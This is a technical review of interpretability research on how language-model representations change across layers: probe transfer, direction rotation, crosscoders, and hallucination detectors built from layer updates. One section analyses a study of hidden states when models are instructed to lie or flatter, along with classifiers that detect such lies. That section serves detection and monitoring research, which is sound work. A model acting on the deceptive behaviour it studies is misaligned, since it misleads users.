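Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found a different pattern in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. They tested each model on 156 to 167 pairs of sentences for words that have unrelated meanings. In GPT-2, the mean cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the word's two hidden states was 0.069 in early layers, 0.215 in middle layers and 0.167 in late layers. The distance also peaked in the middle layers of the other two models, though it rose again in Qwen's last layer.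 Predictions read with the logit lens kept diverging. In GPT-2, the KL divergence between them rose from 2.1 in early layers to 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late layers.

GPT-2 Small appears in both studies, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. More likely, the studies compared different vectors. Scott and colleagues used the hidden state of the ambiguous word itself. Pandey and colleagues describe using a single token for single-word concepts and averaging over longer prompts. Their reported factors suggest that they averaged here. TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 encode word order inside attention, so a given word has the same input vector in every sentence. If Pandey and colleagues had used only the ambiguous word's vector, the distance at the input would have been zero, and the increase could not be expressed as a finite factor. If they did average, they compared whole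 sentences with different words, so the growing distance is weak evidence about the ambiguous word.

Scott and colleagues' design has its own weakness. Their models read from left to right, so a hidden state can only reflect the words up to that point. In one of their examples, "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank", so any difference between the state at "bank" here and in another sentence must come from the earlier words or the position. They did check the effect of word order in Llama by comparing the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in middle layers was 0.22, against 0.55 for ambiguous words. But unlike the sentences for the two senses of an ambiguous word, the reordered sentences contained the same words.

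Scott and colleagues also copied the ambiguous word's hidden state from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. After a swap in the early layers of GPT-2, about a third of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence, compared with 77% to 79% for middle layers and 96% to 97% for late ones. They take this as evidence that late states still determine the output despite their similarity. But if the prediction is read at the swapped token, the late result is almost guaranteed, because the model computes the prediction from that token's last hidden state. The middle-layer result is more informative, since the remaining layers could still have drawn on the original sentence and changed the prediction back.

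Di Sipio and colleagues used sentences that were more alike. They compared the path of "bank" in "They went to the river bank yesterday" with its path after they removed either "river" or "yesterday". Across 50 such sets in BERT, removing the word that showed which meaning was intended generally changed the path more than removing the other word. BERT reads in both directions, so word order was less of a problem. But "river" is also closer to "bank" than "yesterday" is, and removing a neighbouring word might have a larger effect even when no word is ambiguous.

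Cosine distance can fall between layers even if the two senses haven't moved closer together. For example, if two hidden states share a component of length 1, and each also has its own component of length 1 for its sense, with all three components perpendicular, their cosine distance is 0.5. If later layers double the shared component and leave the others unchanged, the cosine distance falls to 0.2, while the ordinary distance between the states stays at 1.41. Scott and colleagues argue against a related explanation by citing evidence that hidden states in such models are most concentrated in a few directions in the middle layers, where they found the greatest separation, but that evidence is about hidden states in general. Subtracting the average hidden state at each layer before comparing the two senses would test whether a growing shared component explains the late decline.

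## How the directions that carry a concept move between layers

A token's path shows how far its hidden state moves between layers, but not what happens to any one piece of information in it. To track one piece, an analyst can apply the same linear probe to several layers instead of retraining it at each one. The probe reads a property along one direction, set by its weights, so this tests whether the property stays readable along that direction.

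### Applying a frozen probe to other layers

In the transfer test, the analyst trains a probe with weights w_i and constant b_i at layer i, freezes it, and applies it to hidden states from layer j:

A(i, j) = accuracy of the score w_i·h_j + b_i on held-out examples

In a model with 32 layers, this gives a 32 by 32 table of scores. Retraining the probe at every layer produces only the ordinary probe scores on the diagonal, where i = j. If a layer turned the property's direction by 90 degrees, as in the earlier two-coordinate example, the diagonal wouldn't change, but the scores for pairs of layers on opposite sides of the turn would drop to chance.

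A low score away from the diagonal indicates a change of direction only if the diagonal scores for both layers are high. If the probe already fails at layer i, it never found a usable direction, so its failure at layer j is no evidence that the direction changed. The threshold set by b_i can also fail even though the direction still works, for example because hidden states grow longer with depth. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the probe ranks the examples.

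*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses probes that predict how strongly a model prefers different options, and compares the angles between probes from different layers with how well each probe works at other layers. The probes form two groups, one from layers 2 to 17 and one from layers 29 to 59. Probes in the later group have cosines of at least 0.5 with one another and are nearly perpendicular to the early probes. Transfer follows the same pattern: probes from layer 26 onward predict well at any other layer in that range, but probes transfer poorly between early and late layers in either direction.

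However, a moderate rotation of a concept's direction may hardly affect a probe's performance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares models instead of layers. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, then applied them unchanged to two later versions of each model. The separating direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

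Suppose the average hidden states of two classes are 3 units apart, and individual states scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe along the line between the averages then has an AUROC of 0.98. Turning the probe by 35 degrees lowers this to 0.96, and turning it by 60 degrees lowers it to 0.86. Real hidden states scatter more in some directions than in others, so a small turn towards a highly variable direction could lower the AUROC more than it would in this example.

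### A board representation that appears at layer 4

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) used the transfer test on an eight-layer Transformer they had trained to solve Sudoku. In this puzzle, each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. The model reads the given digits as a list, then writes its moves one by one. It solved 97.5% of 150,000 test puzzles.

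Researchers trained 243 probes, one for each pairing of a digit with a row, column or box, to predict whether the digit was already there. The probes read the token that marks the end of the given digits. In the middle layers, they correctly predicted which digits were present in all 27 rows, columns and boxes at once. Probes for the digit in each individual cell peaked at about 80% accuracy. An analyst who had tested only cells would have concluded that the model keeps an imperfect record of the board.

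Row, column and box probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly at one another's layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the representation is absent from the early layers, appears at layer 4 and then keeps the same directions. The transfer scores are strong evidence that the directions stay the same from layer 4 on. The failure of the early probes alone could also mean that the directions turned at layer 4, but the probes reached perfect accuracy at their own layers only from the middle of the model on, which fits a representation that is still forming in the early layers.

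Calling the information "absent" may still be too strong. The score counts a digit as correct only if all 27 answers are right. If each answer were right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all 27 would be right only 6% of the time. Much of the missing information may also still be at the tokens for the given digits, not yet gathered by attention.

The same study shows that a transfer score can fall sharply even when the direction hasn't changed. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the frozen probes to later moves in a puzzle, exact accuracy fell towards zero, but AUROC in the middle layers stayed at 1.0. As the grid fills up, almost every digit is present almost everywhere, so a threshold learned on the starting grid no longer fits.

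To test whether the model uses these directions, they took 300 grids and changed the hidden state h so that a digit d already seemed present in the row, column and box of the cell where the model was about to write it:

h′ = h + Σ (w·h_next − w·h) w

The sum runs over the three probe directions w, each scaled to length 1, and h_next is the hidden state after the move. Intervening at layer 4 lowered the model's score for the move by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The model's first choice changed in 99% of cases. When the intervention was at layer 3 or 4, the new first choice was still a legal move 73% to 76% of the time.

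### Testing for step-by-step updates

Retraining at every layer is still the right method for finding out when a property becomes readable. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how models follow a changing situation. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". A model could apply the relevant instructions one after another across its layers, so that an early layer holds the contents after the first instruction and a later layer holds the contents after the second.

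At every layer, Tang and colleagues trained yes-or-no probes on the last token, "the". They used 100 probes, one per object, for the final contents of the box and another 100 for each earlier stage. If the model worked step by step, the probes for earlier stages should have been most accurate in earlier layers. In CodeLlama 13B, they were less accurate than the probes for the final contents, but their accuracy peaked at around the same depth. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant instructions in parallel once it reaches the question.

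The small models that Li and colleagues trained to track shuffles combined steps layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suggest that their texts remove the need for this by naming every object, so a model can look up the answer without working out each intermediate stage. Linear probes could miss intermediate stages stored in some other form, but the models' mistakes also fit the parallel account. CodeLlama seemed to mark a removed object as gone altogether rather than gone from a particular box. When a text said to remove an object from a box it wasn't in, such as a hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama omitted the object from the contents of its actual box 84% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 49% of the time.

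A transfer test could add to this evidence by applying a frozen probe for the box's final contents to earlier layers. If the model kept one record of the box and rewrote it at each step, the probe should output the earlier contents.

### How far a concept's direction turns

One can also compare directions without training a classifier. The analyst collects texts that express a concept and matched texts that don't, averages the hidden states of each group at layer l, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction u_l.

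Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured these directions at the last token for 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 models. Henry divided each model's layers into zones around the depths where the two groups were best separated, then compared the directions at the two ends of a zone. The mean cosine was 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. By Henry's measurement, estimation noise alone would lower the cosine only to about 0.970, so it explains little of the change in direction. Henry takes the absolute value of each cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no change.

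The difference between two groups of texts combines everything that distinguishes them, so u_l can turn between layers without any single concept changing direction. If the difference mainly reflects word choice in early layers and meaning in later ones, u_l will turn even if the directions for word choice and meaning both stay fixed.

Directions were more stable from the end of one zone to the next layer, with a mean cosine of 0.828 in the 598 cases where Henry could compare different layers. Probes taken just after a zone beat probes from the best-separated layer in 341 of 493 cases, but they beat probes from other layers at a similar depth in only 263, close to half. The advantage therefore seems to come from probing later in the model rather than from waiting until the direction settles. Henry withdrew several claims in the second version of the paper, and these results need independent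 replication.

How to interpret a change in a concept's direction between layers depends on which other directions change with it. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that one can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing the function the model computes. The skip connections require the same rotation Q at every layer, so the angle between a concept's directions u_i and u_j at layers i and j stays the same, because (Qu_i)·(Qu_j) = u_i·u_j.

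A layer can nevertheless turn many directions together, which amounts to rewriting the hidden states in new coordinates. Frozen probes would fail, but the angles between concepts would stay the same, and later layers could use the hidden states just as easily. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found this pattern in steering directions, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. The directions turned with depth but their relations to one another stayed the same, so the study compares directions only within the same layer.

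*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) shows how much a change of coordinates can affect a probe. Applied directly, probes from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had an average AUROC of 48.0% on each other's hidden states, slightly below chance. Describing each hidden state relative to 300 reference examples raised AUROC to 94.0%. Layers of one model are more likely to share coordinates than separate models are, because skip connections link them, but a similar check would work for layers. One could fit a rotation between two layers on unrelated texts, apply it to the probe and test transfer again. If the probe then worked, the layers in between probably moved many directions together, and if it still failed, they probably changed the probe's concept relative to others.

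### Directions under honest and lying prompts

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, avoid the problem of shared turns by comparing two directions at the same layer. They ask a model whether statements are true or false, once with an instruction to answer normally and once with an instruction to lie. For each instruction, they subtract the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, at a single token. They then measure the cosine between the two resulting directions:

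c_l = cos(u_l (honest), u_l (lying))

They call a fall in this cosine with depth "layer-wise rotation", so the term measures how far the two conditions' directions diverge, not how far either direction turns from one layer to the next. Their rotation score, r, is the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half, and it can range from 0 to 2.

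They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B, and their main results come from Llama. With the instruction to lie, the cosine began to fall at around layer 9, passed through 0 in the middle layers and approached −1 near the end. In the sycophancy task, the user stated a wrong opinion and the instruction told the model to agree. The spatial task asked whether an object was on the left or right from the viewpoint of Alice or of Bob, who sat facing her. Hallucination, which was meant as a negative control, compared questions that the model usually answered correctly with ones it usually got wrong. The scores for Llama, averaged over different wordings of the instructions, were:

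| Task | Wordings | Rotation score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Spatial viewpoint | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The p-values come from shuffling the true and false labels 10,000 times. In the sycophancy task, shuffled labels produced a score at least as high as the real one 63% of the time, so that score isn't evidence of rotation, although Yang and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent. The negative control's score is lower but statistically significant. Because r is the largest drop among many pairs of layers, noisy directions can also produce high values, which makes scores hard to compare between tasks.

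Even the clear result for lying may not show that the model turns its representation of truth. Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which the model followed the instruction. For a true statement, the model was therefore about to answer "True" in the honest condition and "False" in the lying one. Suppose that truth and the coming answer have fixed, perpendicular directions t and a, both of length 1, and that the answer's component has size b. The difference between true and false statements is then proportional to t + ba in the honest condition and t − ba in the lying condition, so

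c_l = (1 − b²) / (1 + b²)

As the model converges on an answer, b grows from 0 to 3 and the cosine falls from 1 to −0.8. This gives a rotation score of 1.8, even though neither t nor a has moved. Alice's left is Bob's right, so the spatial task has the same problem.

The hallucination results don't entirely fit this explanation. Wrong answers also reverse the link between truth and the answer word, but true and false statements were less well separated and the cosine showed no consistent reversal. It could help to train a truth probe on early layers and test it on late layers in the lying condition. If the probe still separated true from false statements, the model would have kept its representation of truth while adding the opposite answer. Assigning arbitrary letters to "true" and "false", and changing the assignment between questions, would also separate truth from the answer word.

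Yang and colleagues intervened on individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, rather than on the rotation itself. They replaced the heads' outputs in the honest condition with their average outputs from the lying condition. A few heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, had a large effect on the answer. Replacing the most influential heads together also made the honest direction rotate, whereas replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests a common cause for the rotation and the lie, but doesn't show that the rotation produces the lie. The answer-word explanation predicts the same result, because changing the answer would also change its contribution to the direction.

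The study also tracked individual hidden states through the layers along three directions, which related to truth, the instruction, and whether the model succeeded in lying. A classifier used these paths to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy, where chance is 33%. It scored 77% on unfamiliar wordings of the instructions. When the model had an incentive to mislead, such as a sales target, but no instruction to lie, a classifier trained on explicit lies scored 68%, compared with 82% for one trained on such cases. Without a comparison to a classifier that reads a single late layer, these results don't show that the path adds information.

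### Describing change feature by feature

Sparse dictionaries can describe what changes between layers without a list of named concepts. Whereas a sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state, a transcoder uses a few learned features to predict a component's output from its input, usually for an MLP. As Barez and colleagues write it, for input x and output y:

z = σ(W_in x + b_in)

ŷ = W_out z + b_out

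Each entry of z is the activity of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_out is the vector that the feature writes. The function σ is nonlinear. Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ z_k, where the second term keeps most features inactive. A transcoder shows which inputs activate a feature and what the feature contributes to the layer's update.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that covers several layers at once. A crosscoder computes one set of feature activities from all of the layers and uses it to reconstruct each of them:

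z = ReLU(Σ_l W_in,l h_l + b_in)

ĥ_l = W_out,l z + b_out,l

ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The loss is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors at all layers, plus a penalty on each feature's activity multiplied by the total length of its output vectors. A feature counts as the same across layers if it is active on the same texts, even if its output vector differs between layers.

For example, suppose hidden states have three entries and a crosscoder finds three features, each with an activity of 0 or 1. C is active only if A and B both are. Their output vectors are:

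| Feature | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which persists | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B, which turns | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0, 1) |
| C, which appears | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

The skip connection carries A forward, so the layers don't have to update it. To finish rotating B, layer 3 must add (0, −0.71, 0.29), which removes B from its old direction and strengthens it in the new one. If an MLP makes the whole update, a transcoder could describe it with two features. One would detect B and write (0, −0.71, 0.29), and the other would compute C as ReLU(A + B − 1) and write (0, 1, 0).

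The example also shows how a frozen probe can mislead. A probe for B trained after layer 1 reads the second coordinate. When only B is active, the probe gives 1, 0.71 and 0 after layers 1, 2 and 3. When A is active too, it gives 1, 0.71 and 1, because C now lies along B's old direction. On texts where A and B always occur together, the probe would seem to transfer perfectly to layer 3, although it would be reading C there.

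Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. In a separate experiment, they used a crosscoder to compare an MLP's input with its output. Some features appeared only in the input, some only in the output, and some in both. The shared features often had different directions in the input and output, which suggests that MLPs pass on many features in new directions and could explain part of the drift. They present these results as preliminary.

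A crosscoder feature can have output vectors at many layers without persisting through them. *fmxcoders* reports that the output vectors of standard crosscoder features are spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers effectively determine whether a feature is active. A crosscoder could therefore detect something at one layer and use it to predict what tends to accompany it at the others.

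The features also depend on training. Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word covers it. A general feature could therefore seem to vanish between layers when the autoencoders have only split the concept among their features differently.

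Similar features don't guarantee similar effects on the output. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active after it had written out its reasoning. The overlap was generally high, but it correlated only weakly with how much removing the shared features reduced the probability of the answer.

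Cross-layer transcoders let each feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones, but they take a lot of computation to train. Training a set for Gemma 2 9B took about 3,844 hours on H100 processors, according to Barez and colleagues. They also report that replacing every MLP in an 18-layer model with such a transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only about half of the tested texts. For individual texts, researchers can match the original hidden states exactly by adding correction terms and fixing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. This shows how features affect one another under those attention weights, but not how the model computes the weights.

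## Detecting false answers from updates instead of states

Language models sometimes give false answers, which researchers often call hallucinations. Detecting these answers is a practical way to compare updates with states, because detectors based on either can be tested on the same answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *ICR Probe* that a detector based on updates usually performs better than one based on hidden states. However, their detector also uses attention and reads every layer, so its success doesn't show that updates are more informative than states.

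### How the ICR score works

The ICR score, short for "Information Contribution to Residual Stream", compares the direction of a token's update with the tokens that the model attended to. Write Δ_i for the update that a layer makes to token i, and h_j for the hidden state of token j after that layer. For each token j in the context, Zhang and colleagues compute

p_ij = (Δ_i · h_j) / |h_i|

This value is high when the update points towards token j's hidden state. A softmax turns the values for all context tokens into proportions P. Zhang and colleagues then average the layer's attention scores over its heads and apply a softmax to get a second set of proportions, Q. They keep the 20 tokens with the most attention and compare P with Q on those tokens, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

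JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

It is 0 when P and Q are the same and, with logarithms to base 2, never exceeds 1.

For example, suppose a text has three tokens, and their hidden states after a layer are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The layer has just moved the third token from (−0.4, 0.8), so its update is (1, 0). The values of p are 1, 0 and 0.6, which the softmax turns into 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33. The score depends on where the third token's attention went:

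| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | ICR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update (P) | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 | – |
| Attention (Q), case A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Attention (Q), case B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Zhang and colleagues average the scores over the answer's tokens to get one number per layer. For Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers, the ICR Probe is a small network that uses these 42 numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. It has about 16,000 weights and learns them from labelled answers.

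The paper describes the method inconsistently in ways that matter for reproducing it. The formula divides by |h_i|, but the explanation below it refers to the length of h_j. As written, the formula could let a context token with a very long hidden state largely determine P, and the first token of a text often has such a state. The pseudocode also trains a logistic regression on each layer's highest token score, whereas the text describes a network trained on averages. A logistic regression is unlikely to match the reported results, because adding hidden layers to the network improved performance considerably, for example from 0.641 with one layer to 0.800 with four for Gemma-2 on TriviaQA.

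### Does a high score mean the MLP made the update?

Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update and a high score as a sign that the MLP did. In Qwen2.5, the average score was low in layers 0 to 3, peaked around layers 10 to 15 and declined after layer 21, with similar curves on all four datasets. They infer that the model gathers context early, retrieves stored knowledge in the middle and returns to the context near the end.

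This interpretation assumes that attention moves a token towards the hidden states it attends to. But attention multiplies those states by learned matrices before adding them, which can change their direction completely. In case B, the matrices could turn token 2's state from (0, 1) towards (1, 0). Attention alone could then produce the whole update, mostly from token 2, and the score would still be 0.30.

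The score also depends on the update's length. If the update in the example were twice as long, with the same direction and final states, P would become 0.63, 0.09 and 0.28, and the score would change. A high score therefore doesn't identify which component made the update. The score may still help detect false answers, since detection requires only that it differ reliably between correct and false ones.

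### Results on four datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 10,000 examples from each of four question-answering datasets, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. HaluEval was built for detecting hallucinations, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

The main rival was SAPLMA, a method by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) that trains a classifier on hidden states from selected layers. Four other baselines used the probabilities of the generated words, the attention pattern, or linear probes that estimate how much the meaning of a model's answers would vary. The table gives each detector's AUROC for ranking correct answers above false ones:

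| Model | Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | ICR Probe | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.819 | 0.775 |
| | Best other | 0.745 | 0.653 | 0.720 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ICR Probe | 0.800 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.775 | 0.823 |
| | Best other | 0.737 | 0.650 | 0.686 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3 8B | ICR Probe | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.798 | 0.733 |
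| | SAPLMA | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| | Best other | 0.738 | 0.720 | 0.672 | 0.712 |

The ICR Probe beat every baseline in 10 of the 12 comparisons and lost to SAPLMA on TriviaQA for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. Its AUROC was on average 0.025 higher than SAPLMA's, but about two thirds of that lead came from SQuAD, and the lead on the other three datasets averaged 0.011. With 2,000 test answers, half false, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues averaged several training runs but don't report how much the runs varied.

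The ICR Probe beat SAPLMA on all four datasets with the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, though only by about 0.01 on TriviaQA. SAPLMA scored 0.823 on TriviaQA with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.752 with the smaller model and 0.776 with the larger one. The ICR Probe's clearest loss may therefore be partly due to an unusually good result for SAPLMA.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well detectors transfer to new datasets by training them on one dataset and testing them on another. With Gemma-2, AUROC fell by an average of 8.61% for the ICR Probe and 10.18% for SAPLMA. For the other two models, they report transfer only for the ICR Probe. Its average AUROC on new datasets was 0.714 for Qwen2.5 and 0.685 for Llama-3, compared with 0.776 and 0.764 on the datasets it was trained on. A Llama-3 probe trained on SQuAD scored only 0.566 on TriviaQA, close to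 the 0.5 expected from guessing. This may be because the TriviaQA questions came without supporting passages, and a score based on context tokens could behave differently when there is little context.

In another test on Gemma-2, Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention proportions with equal ones. The score then measures only how unevenly the update points towards the context tokens, so cases A and B in the example would both score 0.03. AUROC fell to 0.799 on HaluEval, 0.777 on SQuAD, 0.783 on HotpotQA and 0.772 on TriviaQA. These scores are still far above chance, but below SAPLMA's on every dataset except SQuAD. So for Gemma-2, most of the ICR Probe's wins over SAPLMA depended on attention information, which SAPLMA doesn't receive.

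### The effect of reading every layer

Updates might reveal more than the states at a single layer because differences between questions can hide the change a layer makes. Suppose one entry of the hidden state varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1, regardless of whether the answer will be correct. A layer then adds 0.2 to it for correct answers and subtracts 0.2 for false ones. A probe that reads this entry after the layer ranks a correct answer above a false one only 61% of the time, while a probe that reads the update does so every time.

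But a linear probe that reads the states both before and after the layer is always right too, because it can subtract one from the other. For any direction w,

w · (h_(l+1) − h_l) = w · h_(l+1) − w · h_l

An update is the difference between the states of consecutive layers, so a linear probe on the states of all layers can compute anything that a linear probe on their updates can. If a probe on updates outperforms one on the states of only a few layers, the advantage may come from using more layers.

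The ICR Probe's results suggest that the number of layers matters. For Qwen2.5 on HaluEval, a single number from the best layer came close to SAPLMA, a classifier trained on whole hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.769 against 0.780. The full ICR Probe, which combines the layers' scores, reached 0.800. For Gemma-2, the probe's average AUROC over the four datasets was 0.825 with all layers, 0.797 without the early layers, 0.749 without the middle ones and 0.770 without the late ones. SAPLMA averaged 0.781, so removing either the middle or the late layers eliminated the ICR Probe's average lead.

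The comparison would be fairer if it included a state probe that reads many layers. Zhang and colleagues mention that CH-Wang and colleagues (2024) combined several probes, but leave that method out of their own comparison. They note that it takes a lot of compute to train and needs extensive tuning. Joining the hidden states of all 42 layers would also give a classifier well over 100,000 input features with only 8,000 training answers per dataset, so it could easily overfit.

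One could avoid this by training a linear probe on the hidden states at each layer and giving the 42 probes' outputs to the same small network. The network's inputs should come from answers the linear probes had not seen in training. If the ICR Probe still performed better, the number of layers couldn't explain its advantage. If the two performed equally well, the benefit would probably come from summarising each layer in one number, whether that number described an update or a state.

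Such a comparison should also use the same tokens for both methods. Zhang and colleagues average over the whole answer but describe SAPLMA as relying on selected tokens. The choice could matter because some words are much more informative than others. When they applied the trained ICR Probe to individual tokens, it gave "hectares" in one false answer a 4% probability of being correct and "Vietnam" in another 19%, but it gave "The" 98%. These are only a few examples from a probe trained on averages, so they don't show which tokens would work best.

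### Models without attention

The ICR score can't be applied unchanged to a Mamba model, because the model has no attention proportions to compare with P. The nearest substitute comes from expanding the recurrence of the state-space component. The contribution of an earlier token j to its output at token t is

C_t A_t A_(t−1) … A_(j+1) B_j u_j

The factors before u_j determine how strongly token j affects token t, much as an attention weight does. Unlike attention weights, they differ between entries of the vector, can be negative and needn't add up to 1. An analyst could average their absolute values and rescale the result, but this new score would need its own tests.

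The version with equal proportions needs no attention weights if it uses all context tokens instead of the 20 that received the most attention. It would work for any model with a residual stream, although the results for Gemma-2 suggest that it would detect fewer false answers. In a hybrid model, the original score is available only at the attention layers.

### Scores that need no labelled answers

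Unlike the ICR Probe, some detectors based on changes between layers need no training. Chain-of-Embedding (Yiming Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracks an answer's average hidden state through the layers and combines the size and angle of its changes into one score. Vilas and colleagues (2025) instead used changes over a written solution to predict whether a reasoning model's answer was correct.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, combine changes between layers with changes between tokens. At each generated token, they measure how far each layer moves the hidden state and how far the state at that layer is from the previous token's state. Their score, StALT, averages the distances between tokens, weighted by a softmax over the lengths of the layer updates, so layers with longer updates count more.

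On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the AUROCs for four of their seven models were:

| Score | Qwen3 8B | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter output | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Chain-of-Embedding (CoE-R) | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Average change between layers | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Average change between tokens | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
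| StALT | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Chain-of-Embedding ranked the answers well for Qwen2.5-Math but mostly the wrong way round for Qwen3 8B. Across seven models and five sets of questions, its AUROC was below 0.5 in 15 of 35 cases. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.29 into 0.71, but knowing when to reverse it requires labelled answers, and the method's main attraction is that it doesn't need them. The ICR Probe avoids this problem because its network learns from labels how each layer's score relates to correctness. Training on labels also gives it an advantage over the untrained baselines that is unrelated to its use of updates.

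The average length of layer updates was a poor predictor for Qwen3 8B, and changes between tokens did much better. StALT uses layer updates only to decide which layers count. Furuya and Tanimura also tried the reverse, averaging the layer updates and using changes between tokens as weights. For the three Qwen3 models on MATH-500, this lowered AUROC from 0.69–0.78 to 0.35–0.40.

StALT may use less of the layer information than its formula suggests. If two layers have updates of length 50 and 45, the softmax gives the first over 99% of their combined weight. Furuya and Tanimura tested the effect of this concentration by dividing the lengths by a constant before the softmax. For Qwen3 8B, AUROC was 0.7416 for every constant tested from near 0, where only the longest update counts, up to 10. In that model, StALT therefore seems to depend on a single layer at each token. If this is usually the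 last layer, which makes a large update in many models, StALT mostly measures how much the final hidden state changes from one token to the next.

Reasoning models tend to write more when they fail, so preferring shorter outputs did about as well as StALT in several models. StALT still predicted correctness among Qwen3 4B's solutions of similar length, which suggests that it isn't just an indirect measure of length.

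Fine-tuning can also change what a given score means. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on worked solutions, its accuracy on the same problems rose slightly while StALT fell steadily. A threshold chosen before fine-tuning would have marked more answers as false, even though fewer were. Furuya and Tanimura did not test the ICR Probe, so their results concern updates as a source of information, not the probe's particular score.

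### Which part of a layer to probe

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compare states and parts of updates more directly. They trained over 144,000 linear probes on eight vectors inside each Transformer layer. Nearly 90,000 were on image models, and most of the rest were on nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. In the notation used earlier, where h′ is the state between attention and the MLP, the vectors are:

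| Probed vector | What it contains | Type |
|---|---|---|
| MHA | Attention's contribution | Part of the update |
| FC2 | The MLP's contribution | Part of the update |
| RC1 and RC2 | h′ and h_(l+1) | States |
| LN1 and LN2 | Normalised h_l and h′ | Normalised states |
| FC1 and Act | Values inside the MLP, around its nonlinear step | Neither |

The 24 language tasks involved classifying text, for example by topic or sentiment. Probes worked best on LN2, the normalised state that enters the MLP, in eight of the nine models, and on FC1 in Gemma 3 4B. Neither part of the update was best in any language model. In the image models, however, Act was best in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, so the best vector depends on the kind of model and task.

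These results don't rule out that updates help to detect false answers. None of the language tasks involved judging whether a model's own answer was true, and the probes used the attention and MLP contributions separately, not their sum. Each probe also used only one vector, so an update that did worse than a state on its own could still improve a probe that used both.

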